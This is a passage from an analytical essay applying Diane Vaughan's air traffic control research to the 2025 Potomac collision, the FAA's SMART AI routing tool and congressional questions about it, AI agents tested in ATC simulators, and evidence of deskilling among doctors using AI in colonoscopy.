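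Quick feedback should have protected the controllers from this kind of drift, but visual separation made the feedback much less informative. Visual separation set no minimum distance, whereas the controllers would otherwise have had to keep helicopters and airplanes one and a half miles apart or 500 feet apart vertically. A crossing that was nearly a disaster could therefore look much like a safe one. No one was tracking how high the helicopters flew, either. Homendy reports that 260 of 523 flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point on the part of the route where the collision happened.

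The collision offers little support for the claim that automation erodes skill. The NTSB found the tower controller properly qualified. He had worked for the FAA since 2016 and had been certified in that position for about eight months. His immediate problem was workload. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters.

More automation might have helped him. The TRACON had a metering system, which schedules aircraft to reach a given point at set times to space them more evenly. According to Homendy, it had been in place for at least ten years and controllers had trained on it, but nobody had activated it. In February 2025 the project was on hold because of budget constraints. Without it, the tower received arrivals closer together than the agreed four miles about 40 percent of the time. This supports Vaughan's complaint about underfunding,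 but the harm here came from not using automation.

Better cockpit equipment might also have helped. The jet's crew got a traffic warning about 19 seconds before the collision, but their system was designed not to give avoidance instructions at such a low altitude. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says a more advanced system could have first alerted them 59 seconds before the collision.

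The tower's warning system is a better example of the liabilities Vaughan describes. It presented every conflict the same way, however serious, and controllers said it often went off when there was none. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are nuisances. The controller responded within about six seconds, but he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. He should have warned both crews and told them where to go.

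The staffing shortage does not explain the collision either. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, but the NTSB found that there were enough people on duty to split the two jobs. Three certified controllers were on a break. Some controllers preferred to combine the jobs so they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. Vaughan thinks that coordination helps keep the system safe, but these controllers saw it as extra work. The tower had also stopped requiring supervisors to record why they combined the jobs, which the NTSB thinks made them less likely to consider the risk.

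Staffing at the tower has since worsened. At the time of the collision, the tower had all 28 certified controllers the FAA authorized, and 25 were available to work. By January 5, 2026, it had 25 of an authorized 30, and 20 were available. It also had only three of its eight authorized supervisors. Several more people were in training. These figures cover one tower in the year after a fatal accident, so they cannot show whether the national shortage that Vaughan described has eased.

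## What does the study imply for AI in safety-critical work?

Vaughan wants controllers to have the best technology available, but she opposes using it to cut their numbers or replace them. The prediction that technology will "likely never" be able to replace controllers came from a Columbia News interviewer, who asked Vaughan why. She answered by describing how controllers negotiate, catch errors and adapt.

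Vaughan described air traffic control as she had seen it up to 2017, when controllers worked with conventional automation that followed procedures set by its designers. She did not study systems that learn from data, so applying her findings to AI is an inference that her fieldwork did not test. The FAA's new planning system is a good place to test that inference because it puts AI into the same organization she studied.

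### How SMART works

In June 2026 the FAA hired a software company, Air Space Intelligence, to build two connected systems, described in the agency's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). One is a new data system for the Command Center, which balances traffic across the country. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), uses that data to adjust schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026).

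Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, describe the same sequence:

1. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and identifies places where traffic could exceed capacity.
2. FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
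3. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace.
4. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.
5. Controllers remain responsible for separation.

Suppose the software predicts at noon that storms will block a route into Dulles at five o'clock. The specialists might recommend a longer route for a flight that is still at its gate. If the local managers agree, the aircraft later reaches controllers from a different direction, and they handle it as they would any other. A bad recommendation could overload a sector, but it would not by itself put two aircraft on a collision course without a controller monitoring them.

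The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On November 10 it announced that it was expanding the system to all 22 centers, though its own podcast gives the number of centers as 21. It said 180 flights had by then taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each.

That comes to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days, at between three and four flights a day. Reagan National alone handled about 800 airline flights a day in 2024. The results are encouraging for the rerouted flights, but there were too few of them to show much about the system as a whole. The results also leave out how many recommendations local managers turned down, whether the reroutes added work in other sectors, and how many of these flights the Command Center would have rerouted anyway.

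### What lawmakers asked

More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA on October 9 to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety review, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage.

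They also asked what the controllers' union, NATCA, had said when consulted, and whether the FAA had met its obligations to bargain with or notify its workers. These questions are directly relevant to Vaughan's account, in which controllers can argue with managers partly because the union backs them.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied on television that SMART was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace, Shepardson reports. Duffy has a point, because the recent cybersecurity incidents the lawmakers cited involved AI agents that could act on their own, while SMART only makes forecasts and suggestions for people to consider. But his reply does not answer the questions about testing and training, which apply to simple software too. The FAA's November announcement did not address them either, according to Pope and Ryan.

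Private reassurance seems to have had only a limited effect. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that Representative Don Beyer felt better about SMART after talking with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, but Beyer signed the letter a week later.

The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. Counting from the launch, that period would have ended around December 20, and the FAA announced the expansion 40 days before then. It may have had good reasons, since the early reroutes apparently went well and managers can decline any suggestion. But the unplanned problems Vaughan describes tend to appear slowly, and 50 autumn days in one region did not include a season of winter storms or summer thunderstorms.

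### Checking SMART against Vaughan's list

Several of the effects Vaughan expects from any large change raise questions about SMART, including who may refuse a recommendation. In Vaughan's account, a controller can keep an aircraft out of a crowded sector by saying "unable." SMART leaves that power in place but adds an earlier decision about whether to accept its recommendation, and reports differ on who makes it. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that controllers can heed or ignore the advice. Pope and Ryan say that local managers decide. If they are right, a manager could accept a reroute that controllers think is a mistake, and the controllers would have to deal with it once the aircraft was on its way. The lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it,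 and whether anyone records the override.

Refusing a recommendation also has to be easy in practice. By the time it reaches a facility, specialists in Washington and staff at the Command Center have both sent it on, and a busy manager may not want to argue with them. The lawmakers cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, especially when overworked. Before the 2025 collision near Reagan National, a request for fewer arrivals got no further up the FAA because it was "too political", so local managers may not always speak up.

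Controllers may have had little say in the design of SMART, since only 13 weeks passed between the contract announcement and the launch. The company's chief executive called its technology "commercially proven" and said major airlines already used it. That is some evidence that the software works, but each airline wants to get its own flights through, and controllers have to fit everyone's flights together. Controllers could still change SMART during the 12-year contract, as Boston's controllers changed their new radar room after they moved in, but they would need time away from traffic to do it.

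Airlines seem to have had trouble finding out how the system would work. Their trade association praised the FAA's cooperation in June. Days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Politico's reporting, cited in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026).

Now that SMART covers the whole country, it will be harder to judge whether its recommendations suit local conditions. A route that looks empty in the data may be one that controllers avoid for reasons the data leaves out, such as an awkward crossing or a neighboring facility that often refuses handoffs. Records of the recommendations each center turns down would therefore be among the most useful information the FAA could collect. If one center turns down far more than the others, either its managers are stubborn or the software lacks information about its airspace. The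 FAA could find out which by asking the controllers there.

Because SMART does not separate aircraft, it should not directly erode controllers' ability to do so unaided, as Vaughan feared automated routes would. Traffic planners are more exposed, since they might lose the habit of working out for themselves how a storm will spread delays. SMART could still affect controllers indirectly. If it prevents most badly congested afternoons, newer controllers will get less practice at handling them, and the congestion that remains will come from events the software failed to predict. The FAA could check for loss of skill by running regular exercises without SMART and comparing the results over several years.

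Vaughan's framework also raises the question of how airlines will use the capacity SMART frees. Bedford said in June that the new systems would ease controllers' workload. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* also lists "capacity for new airlines, cargo operators, and advanced air mobility aircraft" (a category that includes air taxis) among the benefits. If airlines fill the spare capacity with flights, it cannot also ease controllers' workload, and controllers will have less slack on days when the forecast is wrong.

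SMART could use staffing data to steer traffic away from a facility that is short of controllers, which would protect the people on duty. But this could also make the shortage easier to tolerate, so Congress and the FAA might be less likely to fix it.

### Can a machine learn what controllers cannot explain?

SMART assists people, so it does not test whether controllers can be replaced. The argument that they cannot is roughly that safe control depends on skills that even experts cannot fully put into words, while software can do only what somebody has written down. On this view, software cannot take over the most important parts of the job.

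Vaughan's account of embodied skill supports the first step, that controllers' skill is tacit. So does the comparison to Michael Polanyi's novice radiologist made by Daniel Little, the philosopher who writes Understanding Society. The second step, that machines can only follow rules programmers have written out, was a fair description of the automation Vaughan saw, but it is false of machine learning. A system trained on enough labeled X-rays can learn patterns that nobody has described to it, and developers have built many such systems to read medical images. Little's example therefore now counts against the conclusion that no machine can acquire a tacit skill. The fact that a skill is tacit shows only that programmers cannot write it out as rules.

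Researchers have begun to try this with air traffic. In Britain, Project Bluebird brings together NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers train AI agents in a "digital twin", a computer model of real airspace built from recorded traffic. They have also designed a test, based on the regulated simulator course that trainee controllers take, in which human instructors judge the agents' performance. This is a better test than counting conflicts, because an instructor can mark down a solution that keeps aircraft apart but leaves the next controller with traffic that is hard to manage.

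In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) connected language models to an air traffic simulator and gave them tools to inspect the traffic and issue commands. The agents could also consult a library of lessons from earlier simulations. The best version resolved all but one of 120 scenarios in which up to four aircraft were about to come too close.

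Language models have improved greatly since then, so the one failure is a poor guide to what current models would do. The small size of the test is a more lasting problem. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even a perfect score on 120 scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 40. To show a rate below one in a million, testers would need about three million scenarios without a failure, and those scenarios would have to resemble real traffic.

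They would also have to include failures between people, such as the missed and blocked radio messages that contributed to the 2025 collision. Even if an agent resolves every conflict when pilots hear and obey every instruction, that doesn't show it could have prevented that accident.

Some of what Vaughan observed would be harder for an AI to learn than radar patterns. Recorded traffic shows what controllers did, but not what they overheard across the room or why they expected a colleague to refuse. But controllers need ethnocognition, their shared knowledge of one another's habits, partly because they cannot know what their colleagues are thinking. Software agents could exchange their plans, so a fully automated system might need less of this skill. The difficult period would be when people and machines hand aircraft to each other and neither can predict the other well.

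Controllers' ability to improvise is the better argument for keeping them. Nobody had data on emptying the national airspace before September 11, 2001. Developers can simulate many emergencies, but only ones they think of, and a system's skill in those is weak evidence of how it would handle others. Still, controllers that day mostly combined familiar actions toward a simple goal, and a capable AI agent might be able to do the same. Vaughan shows that people are very good at this work and that those who change it should expect surprises, but her evidence could not have shown that machines can never learn it.

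### A measured case of lost skill

Vaughan could not measure how much skill controllers lost to automation, but research on doctors has come closer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The centers had introduced AI that points out possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Afterwards the doctors used it for some examinations and not for others.

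The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

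AI may not have caused the decline in the doctors' unaided performance. The doctors examined different patients in the two periods, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the groups may have differed in other ways. The centers also did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would grow, level off or disappear with practice. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout and compare the two groups' unaided performance.

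The experienced doctors in the Polish study may have become less attentive when the AI was off. Vaughan was mainly concerned about a different problem, new controllers who had never learned to manage without automated routes, and the study includes no beginners. Still, if the effect is real, it suggests that employers should not count on experienced staff as a reliable backup just because they once did the job unaided.

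### From air traffic control to general-purpose AI

The inference is stronger for planning software than for general-purpose AI, which people use for many kinds of work, from writing code to giving medical advice. Vaughan found that people in control rooms corrected small errors quickly, which requires being able to see the errors. Controllers handle certified aircraft flown by licensed pilots who use a standard vocabulary. Controllers also have a numerical standard for separation and usually see within minutes whether an instruction has worked. Somebody who asks an AI system for a legal opinion or software may not discover a mistake for months, and there may be no agreed measure of how close it came to doing harm.

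Air traffic control also changes slowly. Controllers in 2000 were using equipment from the 1960s, so they had had decades to learn its faults. AI companies replace their models within months, so users may have to learn a new model's weaknesses just after adapting to the old one. This makes the kind of repair Vaughan describes harder but arguably more necessary.

AI models also differ from controllers in that they can be copied. A controller's bad habit affects one position, or at worst one facility, but if thousands of organizations use the same model, the same fault can appear in all of them at once, and a second copy checking the first may miss it. A correction can spread just as fast. Boston's senior controllers had to teach newcomers one at a time, whereas a developer can retrain a model and send the new version to every user, though each user then has to find out what else has changed.
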